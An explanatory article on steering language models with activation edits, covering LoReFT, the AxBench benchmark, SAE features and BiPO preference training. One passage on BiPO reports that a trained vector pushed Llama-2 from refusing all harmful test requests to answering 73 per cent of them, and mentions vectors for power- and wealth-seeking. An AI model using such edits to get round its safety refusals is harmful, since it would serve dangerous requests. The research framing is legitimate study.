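# Reference-free representation fine-tuning for steering language models, and whether it closes the gap with prompting

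## How a model is steered by instructions, by vectors and by learned low-rank edits

Steering a language model means changing how a trained model behaves when it is used, without training a new one. The most common way is to write an instruction in the prompt. Researchers have also developed methods that apply a small correction to the numbers passing through a chosen point in the network and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The correction can be as small as one list of a few thousand numbers, and whoever runs the model can turn it on, strengthen it or remove it between requests.

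Reports differ on whether prompting or manipulating a model's internals works better. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and concluded that manipulating the internals tends to control behaviour better. But prompting came first on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, and Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, set out to close that gap by training the edits to the internals differently.

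An operator might want a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer, even when a user asks how to sort a list in Python. The operator could put that instruction in the prompt or edit the model internally. The best-known example of an internal edit is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that was online for 24 hours in 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a combination of neurons that activates when the model encounters a mention or picture of the bridge, and they increased its strength. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the altered model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that an internal edit can be powerful, but it can also interfere with answering the user's question, and an operator usually wants that question answered too.

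### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest model in Google's open Gemma 2 family has 26 layers and a width of 2,304, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, which processes each vector separately.

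A layer takes a linear projection of the vector it receives, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the running total at each token position, which is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

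Editing is practical because layer 11 and the layers above it process a vector added to the residual stream after layer 10 as if it were another layer's output. An instruction in the prompt also changes the residual stream, but less directly. The tokens of "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" have their own residual streams, and attention heads carry information from those streams into the streams of later tokens. An internal edit changes the later tokens' streams directly.

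After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer has probability 0.01. Such products shrink quickly, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum, here −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6, is the log-probability of the response.

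If the word "Golden" appears in an answer about Python, where the unsteered model gives it a probability of, say, one in a million, that one token contributes −13.8. Wu and colleagues note that programming answers that mention the Golden Gate Bridge have a very low probability under the unsteered model, so steering works against the model's tendencies.

### Adding a vector

An activation is a vector that the model computes while producing its answer. An intervention is a function that changes activations during that computation while the model's weights stay frozen. *ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced representation fine-tuning, specifies an intervention by its function, the layer where it acts, and the token positions it edits. Some methods edit every prompt token and every generated token (full-sequence steering), while others edit only some of the prompt tokens (prompt-only steering)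 and rely on attention to spread the effect.

The simplest intervention is the steering vector:

h → h + αw

Here h is the activation, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The vector w, also of length d, is the direction that stands for the concept, and the steering factor α is a number that sets the strength. (Wu and colleagues also include a small learned bias term.) Wehner and colleagues found this kind of addition to be the most popular steering function in the literature. One way to get w is to subtract the model's activations on texts without the concept from its activations on texts with it. Another is to search the activations for recurring features with no concept in mind and label them afterwards, which is how the bridge feature in Claude was found. A third is to learn w by training.

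### Replacing coordinates

LoReFT, short for low-rank linear subspace representation fine-tuning, is a more flexible edit. It picks out a small subspace of the activation space, reads off where the current activation lies in it, and puts a learned value there instead:

h → h + αRᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R is a matrix with r rows and d columns, whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so Rh is a list of r coordinates giving the activation's position in the subspace. W, also r by d, and b, a list of r numbers, produce the new coordinates Wh + b. Training sets R, W and b. Rᵀ, the transpose of R, maps the difference between the new and old coordinates back into the full space. With α at its default of 1, the new coordinates replace the old ones, and everything outside the subspace stays the same.

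The form of LoReFT's edit comes from interpretability research. To test whether a model represents a concept in a given subspace, researchers run the model on a second input, copy the resulting coordinates in that subspace into the run on the first input, and check whether the output changes as expected. LoReFT also replaces the coordinates in a subspace, but training determines the replacement values, so it needs no second input.

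A toy example with made-up numbers shows how this differs from a steering vector. The activation has only two components, and the bridge direction is (0.6, 0.8). During the question about Python, the activation is (2, 1), so its coordinate along the bridge direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. During the question about sights in San Francisco, the activation is (4, 2), so its coordinate is 4.

A steering vector along the bridge direction with α = 5 adds (3, 4) to both activations. For the rank-1 LoReFT edit, let R be the row (0.6, 0.8), W the row (−1, 0) and b = 9. On the Python question, the edit changes the coordinate along the bridge direction from 2 to −2 + 9 = 7. This 5-unit move again adds (3, 4). On the San Francisco question, the edit changes the coordinate from 4 to −4 + 9 = 5, a 1-unit move that adds only (0.6, 0.8).

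| Question | Activation before | Bridge coordinate before | After steering vector (coordinate) | After LoReFT (coordinate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list in Python | (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) (7) | (5, 5) (7) |
| Sights in San Francisco | (4, 2) | 4 | (7, 6) (9) | (4.6, 2.8) (5) |

The steering vector adds the same shift even when the model was already likely to mention the bridge, while the LoReFT edit can learn to add a smaller one in those cases. The steering vector is a special case of the LoReFT edit. If training made W equal to R, Wh and Rh would cancel, leaving h + αRᵀb, so every input would get the same shift.

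A LoReFT edit is a linear map plus a constant, since its formula rearranges to h + αRᵀ((W − R)h + b). Wu and colleagues describe LoReFT as supporting non-linear interventions, which slightly overstates what it does, because any non-linearity in the result has to come from the layers above. The rearranged formula also shows that rank is the number of independent directions an edit can read or write. A LoReFT edit of rank r reads at most r directions, the rows of W − R, and writes along r, the rows of R, while a steering vector reads none and writes along one.

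### Changing weights instead

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an older method and a standard one for cheap fine-tuning, which makes it a useful comparison. It leaves the activations alone and changes the weight matrices that act on them. A layer that used to compute W₀x from its input x now computes

W₀x + BAx

where W₀ is the original frozen matrix, A has r rows and B has r columns, so that the product BA has the same shape as W₀ but a rank of at most r. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the change is nil at first and grows from there. Afterwards one can add BA into W₀ once and for all, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. For steering, Wu and colleagues put a factor α in front of BAx, so that an operator can turn a LoRA edit up and down like a vector.

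Since BAx depends on x, LoRA's update varies with the input, as LoReFT's does. But LoRA cannot edit the residual stream directly, because the stream is a sum and has no weight matrix to modify. LoRA can only change it by modifying the layers that feed it.

Earlier work had found that large trained models can learn a new task even when training can change their weights only within a small random subspace. Hu and colleagues guessed from this that the weight change a task requires also has low rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a rank of one or two was enough, even where the full rank was as high as 12,288.

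At one layer of a model with width d, a steering vector needs d numbers, LoReFT with rank r needs r(2d + 1), and LoRA with the same rank needs 2rd for a d × d matrix. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists a width of 3,584 for the larger Gemma-2-9B.

| Edit at one layer | Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304) | Gemma-2-9B (d = 3,584) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (rank 1) | 2,304 | 3,584 |
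| LoReFT, rank 1 | 4,609 | 7,169 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 18,436 | 28,676 |
| LoRA on one square matrix, rank 1 | 4,608 | 7,168 |
| LoRA on one square matrix, rank 4 | 18,432 | 28,672 |
| The whole square matrix, for scale | 5,308,416 | 12,845,056 |

The smaller model has about 2.61 billion parameters, and a steering vector has less than a millionth as many. Wu and colleagues use LoReFT at rank 4 on four layers. With one shared edit per layer, this requires 73,744 parameters, equal to about 0.003 per cent of the model's total.

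### Why a few directions might be enough

The usual justification for expecting such a small change to control a topic is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized the phrase. If the hypothesis holds for the bridge, a larger activation along one direction means a stronger representation of the bridge, and a rank-1 edit along that direction is enough to steer the model toward it.

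Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that the difference between the vectors for paired words such as "king" and "queen" points the same way for every such pair. The second is that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can measure a concept. The third is that adding a vector changes a concept and nothing else. They prove that the three are connected under a suitable choice of geometry, and that adding the right vector then raises the probability of the target concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it.

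But the proof covers only the representation just before the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments keep finding the strongest steering effects in the middle layers (around the 15th in one 28-layer model). Nobody has a good explanation for this. Linearity in the layers that people edit therefore has to be tested by experiment.

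The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers they use for two-digit addition on a spiral. To move an answer from any weekday to the next, an edit would have to rotate the activation within the plane of the circle. No fixed vector can do that, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. A rank-2 LoReFT edit could in principle, since a rotation replaces two coordinates with a linear function of the same two. Higher rank and dependence on the input should help with concepts like weekdays, but the benefit is less clear for a concept like a bridge.

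The weak version is hard to refute, since any counterexample can be counted as a feature the claim doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues would rather test the claim one case at a time, for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. They would also separate whether a probe can find a feature in the activations from whether the model uses it to produce its output. A successful steering experiment is evidence about the latter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for transformer language models, but that directions approximate some concepts well, and that pushing harder along them often gives more of the concept over a useful range.

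*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proved that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if they must be both stored and read linearly. This supports the hypothesis, since a model can store many features linearly, but the overlap complicates steering. More directions than dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, so a strong push towards the bridge will also move the activation along any other features that overlap with it.

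### Training the edit

Once the form of the edit is settled, training has to find the numbers. The standard method is the language-modelling objective, which makes example responses more likely. For the bridge, the examples are ordinary questions paired with answers that somebody, or another model, has written so as to mention it. With x for the question and y₁ to yₖ for the tokens of the example answer, training minimises

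−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives with the edit in place. At each position the model sees the question and the example answer up to that point, and the loss records how improbable it found the token that really came next. An optimiser then adjusts w, or R, W and b, to bring the loss down, and never touches the model's weights. Most of the pressure falls on the surprising tokens. Lifting "Golden" from one in a million to one in ten takes 11.5 off the loss, more than any adjustment to an already likely word could.

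This loss doesn't use the answer that the model would otherwise have given. A preference objective does, by training on pairs of replies, here one with the bridge and one without, and making the bridge reply more likely relative to the other. Some preference losses also use a reference model, which is the same model without the edit, and score each reply by how much the edit has changed its probability. BiPO (2024) uses a reference model in this way, while RePS (2025) is a preference loss that doesn't need one.

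*ReFT* used the language-modelling objective for its text-generation experiments, but it tested LoReFT as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning a model on a task, not as a way to insert concepts. On eight commonsense question sets, LLaMA 7B averaged 80.2 per cent accuracy with LoReFT and 74.7 with LoRA, which used about 27 times as many trainable parameters. The LoRA figure came from an earlier paper, not a new run. In instruction-following, Llama-2 7B with LoReFT won 85.6 per cent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4, while full fine-tuning won 80.9. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, LoReFT and LoRA scored within about half a point of each other.

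LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, scoring 42.6 per cent on the 7B model against LoRA's 46.9, though the gap narrowed to 1.5 points at 13B. The paper suggests that this is because arithmetic answers involve long chains of reasoning, and an edit to the prompt tokens has less effect as the generated text gets longer. Steering may plausibly have the same problem, since the concept has to last to the end of the answer. However, none of the four benchmarks required the model to work a given concept into an unrelated answer, and the paper compared LoReFT with other fine-tuning methods, not with a prompt that asked for the same thing.

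## AxBench: the 2025 benchmark on which prompting came first

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added two features that earlier tests lacked. It gave each steering method a concept and an unrelated request, and it scored the answers alongside those of a model that had only been given an instruction. The models steered were the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting had the highest average score, followed by fine-tuning methods. Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool behind *Golden Gate Claude*, did so badly that the result started a debate that is still going on.

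### Where the concepts come from

A benchmark like this needs a long list of concepts, and AxBench gets its list from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations at one layer. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

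z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and penalises having many non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a feature and has its own column of W_dec, a direction in the model's activation space. Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 include versions with about 16,000 features per layer, several times the model's width.

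Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable thing. Another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a short label for it, and the website Neuronpedia publishes the labels. AxBench uses 500 labels as concepts for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Typical concepts are "terms related to apple trees" or a rule such as including a telephone number. Each layer has its own list of concepts, so two layers' scores can differ because of the concepts as well as the layers.

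GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes the training data. For each concept there are 72 instructions with answers that contain the concept and 72 other instructions with answers that don't. This costs less than a cent per concept, according to the code page, Stanford NLP's *AxBench*. The trained methods learn each concept from these 144 examples. An SAE doesn't need them, because the feature that supplied the label already exists and its decoder column can serve as a steering vector.

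### Scoring an answer

The test requests come from AlpacaEval, a public collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots. GPT-4o-mini reads each steered answer and gives it three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: one for whether the answer includes the concept (C), one for whether it responds to the instruction (I) and one for fluency (F). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

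*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes several answers from Gemma-2-9B steered with SAE features, along with their ratings. Three of these answers show how the formula works in practice.

| Concept and request | Answer | C, I, F | Ordinary mean | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol; how to say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about heavy drinking | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
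| Poster; review a symphony concert | A review that praises the "orchestral posters" | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China; places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the first answer, the sum in the denominator is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, so the score is 3/2 = 1.5. For the third, 1/I is undefined at I = 0, but the score approaches zero as I does, so the benchmark assigns zero. That seems right, since the user wanted to visit Alabama and the answer is a guide to Beijing. An ordinary mean would rate the guide as highly as the odd concert review.

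An answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, where 0 is outright failure. Because every non-zero score is at least 1, an average below 1 implies a minimum failure rate. A method that averages 0.191 must have scored zero on at least 80.9 per cent of its answers.

### Choosing the steering factor

Because of the zero rule, the score depends heavily on the strength of the edit. If the factor is too small, the concept never appears and C is 0. If it is too large, the output stops addressing the question or becomes repetitive, and I or F is 0. The best factor lies between these extremes and differs from concept to concept.

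AxBench therefore draws ten AlpacaEval instructions per concept and has the steered model answer all of them at each of 14 factors. Five of the instructions are used to pick the factor, and the other five to compute the score. For example, if a steering vector for the bridge averages 0.2 on the first five at a low factor, 0.9 at a middling one and 0.3 at a high one, AxBench picks the middling factor. If the vector then averages 0.7 on the other five, its score for that concept is 0.7. The 0.9 isn't used as the score because a factor that ranks first out of 14 on only five answers probably did so partly by luck. Five answers are also a small sample for picking a factor, so a method may run at the wrong strength on many individual concepts. The average across concepts is more stable because it rests on 2,500 answers per setting.

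For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to always include the concept in its responses. This instruction comes before the user's request, and there is no steering factor to choose.

### Difference-in-means

The simplest way in AxBench to get a direction from the 144 examples is difference-in-means, or DiffMean. It subtracts one average activation at the chosen layer from another:

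w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without)

The method uses no loss function or optimiser, so it is fast, but w is computed without measuring how adding it changes the model's answers. Anything that differs between the two sets of texts ends up in w. In AxBench the two sets also answer different instructions, so part of w may have little to do with the concept.

### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, was new in *AxBench*. It learns a single vector w that has to do two jobs, detecting the concept and steering towards it. A training step on one example goes like this:

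1. At each token position i, compute how strongly the activation points along w, and replace negative values with zero: aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w).
2. Take the k largest of these values in the text and average them, which gives one strength s.
3. Add sw to the activation at every position.
4. Compute the language-modelling loss on the example answer with this edit in place, and add a penalty λ times the sum of the aᵢ that were not among the k largest.
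5. Adjust w to lower the total.

Suppose the detector's values on a four-token text are 0, 0.5, 3 and 5, and k = 2. The strength is the mean of the top two values, (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so every activation moves by 4w. The penalty is λ times the sum of the other two values, or 0.5λ. The loss in step 4 pushes w towards a direction that makes the example answers likely, and DiffMean includes no test of this. The penalty trains the detector to give high values on a few tokens and values near zero on the rest. When an operator later steers with ReFT-r1, the steering factor sets the strength instead of the detector, so the result is an ordinary steering vector.

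### What the methods scored

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

On the 2B model, LoReFT already roughly matched prompting. It scored 0.003 higher on the first list of concepts and 0.009 lower on the second, differences too small to mean much. On the 9B model, it scored about 0.3 lower, which is why prompting beats every edit when scores are averaged over the four settings.

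That gap opened because prompting improved with the larger model and the edits mostly didn't. From the first column to the third, the prompt's score rose by 0.377 and LoReFT's by 0.076, while ReFT-r1's fell by 0.003. The lists of concepts changed too, but the prompt scores similarly on both lists for each model, so the model is the likelier cause. A larger model is better at following instructions, including an instruction to mention apple trees. A method can therefore look competitive on a 2B model only because the prompt is weak there.

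Among the edits, LoReFT's lead over ReFT-r1 is harder to interpret. LoReFT has a higher rank, adapts to the input, acts on four layers and edits only prompt tokens, while ReFT-r1 adds one direction at one layer. The results don't show which of these differences explains the lead, but they suggest that the choice of layer matters. ReFT-r1 scored more than a third lower at layer 31 of the 9B model than at layer 20, while the scores for the prompt and LoReFT, neither of which depends on that one layer, hardly changed.

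In their later paper on RePS, Wu and colleagues suspected that prompting came first because of the training objective. Gemma's developers had tuned the model on human preferences, whereas the edits in AxBench learned only to imitate example answers. AxBench doesn't test this explanation, since LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1 all used the language-modelling objective.

### Why good detectors can be poor steering vectors

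AxBench also tests how well a method recognises texts that contain a concept. The score is the chance that the method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, DiffMean averages 0.942, a linear probe 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938. But the probe's direction is nearly useless for steering, where it averages 0.098, compared with 0.239 for DiffMean and 0.543 for ReFT-r1.

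SAEs show the same split between detection and steering. Besides using the feature that supplied the label, *AxBench* tried a variant called SAE-A, which searches all the features for the one that best separates the training texts. The search raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the original features were often poor detectors of the concepts in their own labels. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it.

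### Choosing features by what they do

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) based their reply to AxBench on this split between input features, which respond to certain tokens in the text, and output features, which make the model produce certain tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it makes the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair". At a suitable strength, it makes the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess. Neuronpedia's labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they describe what the feature responds to.

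To find output features, Arad and colleagues first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest results are the ones the feature ought to promote. Next they run the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and look at the best-placed of those 20 tokens in the model's prediction. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, its value is

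(1 − r/V) p

The output score is this value minus the same value without the edit. For a token near the top of the ranking, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the feature gives to the token it promotes most. The "hair" feature scores 0.808 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. Most high output scores occur in the last third of the layers.

Dropping the features with low output scores raised the results on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model:

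| SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but a good part of it was there before they filtered anything, as the middle row shows. At layer 31, this earlier gain made up three quarters of the total gain over AxBench. They attribute the earlier gain to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering itself added 0.253 at layer 20 and 0.083 at layer 31.

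The filter also removes concepts from the test, because each feature comes with a concept. The last row is therefore an average over only the concepts that SAEs handle well, while the prompt's 1.075 and LoReFT's 0.777 are averages over all 500. Nobody has published those two methods' scores on the remaining concepts alone. Arad and colleagues call the filtered SAEs the best representation-based method at layer 31, but they leave out LoReFT, which scored 0.764 there.

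Selecting features by output score also improves steering on other SAEs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored them by AxBench's method. When they compared SAEs in pairs, the one with more interpretable features also steered better in about 65 per cent of cases, which is not much better than chance. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.142 to 0.255. Their own criterion, which measures how much a feature sharpens or flattens the model's next-token prediction, raised it to 0.289, though they tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the best.

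A method can also use SAE features without leaving out the harder concepts. SAELogits' *Results* describes a 2026 method that builds a steering vector from SAE features and runs on all 500 concepts at layer 31 of the 9B model. It scored 0.351, which is two and a half times AxBench's figure for SAEs and a third of the figure for prompting.

### Giving the features better labels

Inaccurate labels could also explain part of the SAE result. If a feature is labeled "apple trees" but turning it up produces orchards and cider, the SAE gets a zero for concept. The trained methods are unaffected because they learn from texts about apple trees. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much this matters by replacing the labels.

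They ran Gemma-2-9B over posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches on each site. They also tuned the steering strength more carefully than AxBench does, using 20 instructions per feature instead of ten.

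With the new labels, features from several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the 9B model. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels scored close to AxBench's low figures. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so a feature that reliably detects a topic can often make the model produce it too. This fits poorly with the view that detection and steering are separate abilities. Perhaps the earlier detectors responded to something narrower or broader than their labels, and 50 or more human-tagged posts define a topic more precisely.

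Some of the improvement comes from easier concepts. "Baseball" is simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting stayed ahead because it also scored higher on the new labels. But the concept ratings, the only ones that depend on the label, were now nearly as high for the features as for the prompt. Adding the concept through features still spoiled the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and expect prompting to remain the better tool in production. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its own SAEs.

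Both replies weaken AxBench's conclusion about SAEs, but neither brings SAEs level with LoReFT on the 9B model, let alone with prompting. Both start from the features and examine which concepts those features can produce, whereas an operator usually starts from the concept. If no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge passes the filter, the operator can still write 72 answers that mention the bridge and train an edit on them.

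## BiPO: preference training anchored to a reference model

The trained edits in AxBench used the language-modelling objective, but a preference loss for steering vectors already existed. That loss, BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization, 2024), adapts one that developers use to train whole models.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often finish training a chatbot by collecting pairs of replies, asking people which they prefer, and making the preferred replies more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do this with a single loss, known as DPO. For a question x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

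−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here p is a reply's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the preferred reply. A value of 3 means that the reply is now e³, or about 20, times as likely as it was. The second logarithm measures the same for the rejected reply. The factor β scales the difference, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the difference is zero and approaches zero as the difference increases.

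The ratios come from an older procedure, in which a model earns a reward r for good replies and pays a penalty, weighted by β, for moving its probabilities away from the reference model's. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into text where the reward is unreliable, or from giving the same high-reward reply every time. The best possible model under these rules has

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

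where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(p/p₀) + β log Z. The Z term is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves the expression inside DPO's σ, and developers no longer need a separate model to predict rewards.

A shorter form shows what the reference model contributes. Let Δ be log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x), which is positive when the model in training finds the preferred reply likelier, and let Δ₀ be the same quantity for the reference model. The loss is then

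−log σ( β(Δ − Δ₀) )

Δ₀ is fixed for each pair, so DPO measures how much training has changed the relative likelihood of the two replies, regardless of which is now more likely.

### One vector, two directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, adapted DPO to train steering vectors. They criticized earlier researchers for computing vectors from text the model was given rather than text it generated. In one test, they gave Llama-2 a question about whether to keep some buried gold secret, appended the answer "(A)", meaning yes, and added a wealth-seeking vector made from such examples. The model's continuation still recommended honesty. They concluded that activations at the answer letter need not represent the behaviour, and that training should act on the probability of whole replies.

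BiPO trains one vector w, which starts at zero, and uses the model without the vector as the reference. For each batch of pairs, the algorithm draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, adds dw to the activations of every token at one layer, and computes

−log σ( dβ [ log p_dw(yᶜ|x)/p₀(yᶜ|x) − log p_dw(y|x)/p₀(y|x) ] )

Here yᶜ is the reply with the target behaviour and y is the opposite reply. When d is +1, this is DPO with yᶜ as the preferred reply. When d is −1, the minus sign reverses the subtraction in the brackets, so y becomes the preferred reply. The same vector therefore has to promote the behaviour when added and suppress it when subtracted.

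Suppose x is the question about sorting a list in Python, yᶜ mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and y doesn't. The log-probabilities below are made up, and β is 0.1, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

| | log p of bridge reply | log p of plain reply | Change in bridge reply minus change in plain reply | Times dβ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | −90 | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Vector added (d = +1) | −60 | −50 | 30 − (−10) = 40 | 4 | 0.018 |
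| Vector subtracted (d = −1) | −115 | −38 | −25 − 2 = −27 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Both losses are close to zero, so further training on this pair would barely change the vector. Yet with the vector added, the bridge reply is still about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than the plain one.

### The first tests

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B, with roughly 300 to 700 training examples per behaviour. Most of the behaviours were attitudes, such as wanting power or wealth. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 4. On questions about power, Llama-2 averaged 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. A vector for compliance with harmful requests had a larger effect, raising the share of test requests that Llama-2 answered from zero to 73 per cent.

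Steering barely changed Llama-2's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model scored 0.459 unsteered and between 0.454 and 0.460 with any of four attitude vectors added or subtracted. The vectors also worked on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2.

BiPO had a wider range of effects than a LoRA edit trained with DPO or either of two kinds of vector computed from activation differences. But Cao and colleagues didn't compare it with a prompt that asked for the same behaviour. Their questions also invited the behaviour, since a question about becoming president is already about power. None of the tests required the model to bring in an unrelated subject, such as mentioning a bridge in an answer about Python.

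### BiPO on larger models

Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared BiPO with prompting on Gemini 1.5 in *Steering Gemini using BiPO vectors* (2025). They trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their prompting baseline put the same questions, with answers, into the prompt as examples.

On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the examples raised accuracy from 74.6 to 78.8 per cent, while the vector added about 16 points. After Google updated the model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75 to 92.6 per cent, but 256 examples in the prompt reached 95, and so did LoRA. An internal user who had strongly preferred the steered model to a prompted one now strongly preferred the prompted one. The team ended the project and called the result largely negative. They also found that ordinary DPO worked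 about as well as the two-directional version, and recommended it because it is simpler.

Wu and colleagues cite this project as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models, but the results fit a different explanation. The vector helped about as much after the model update as before, and it lost to prompting because the newer model benefited far more from its prompt. Prompting's advantage also grew on AxBench as the model improved.

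BiPO has since worked on a large open model, Llama-3.1-70B. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a BiPO vector on 15,896 pairs of warm and impersonal replies so that they could set a chatbot's warmth precisely in a psychology experiment. In a trial with 297 people, perceived warmth rose almost linearly with the steering factor, with no significant loss of coherence.

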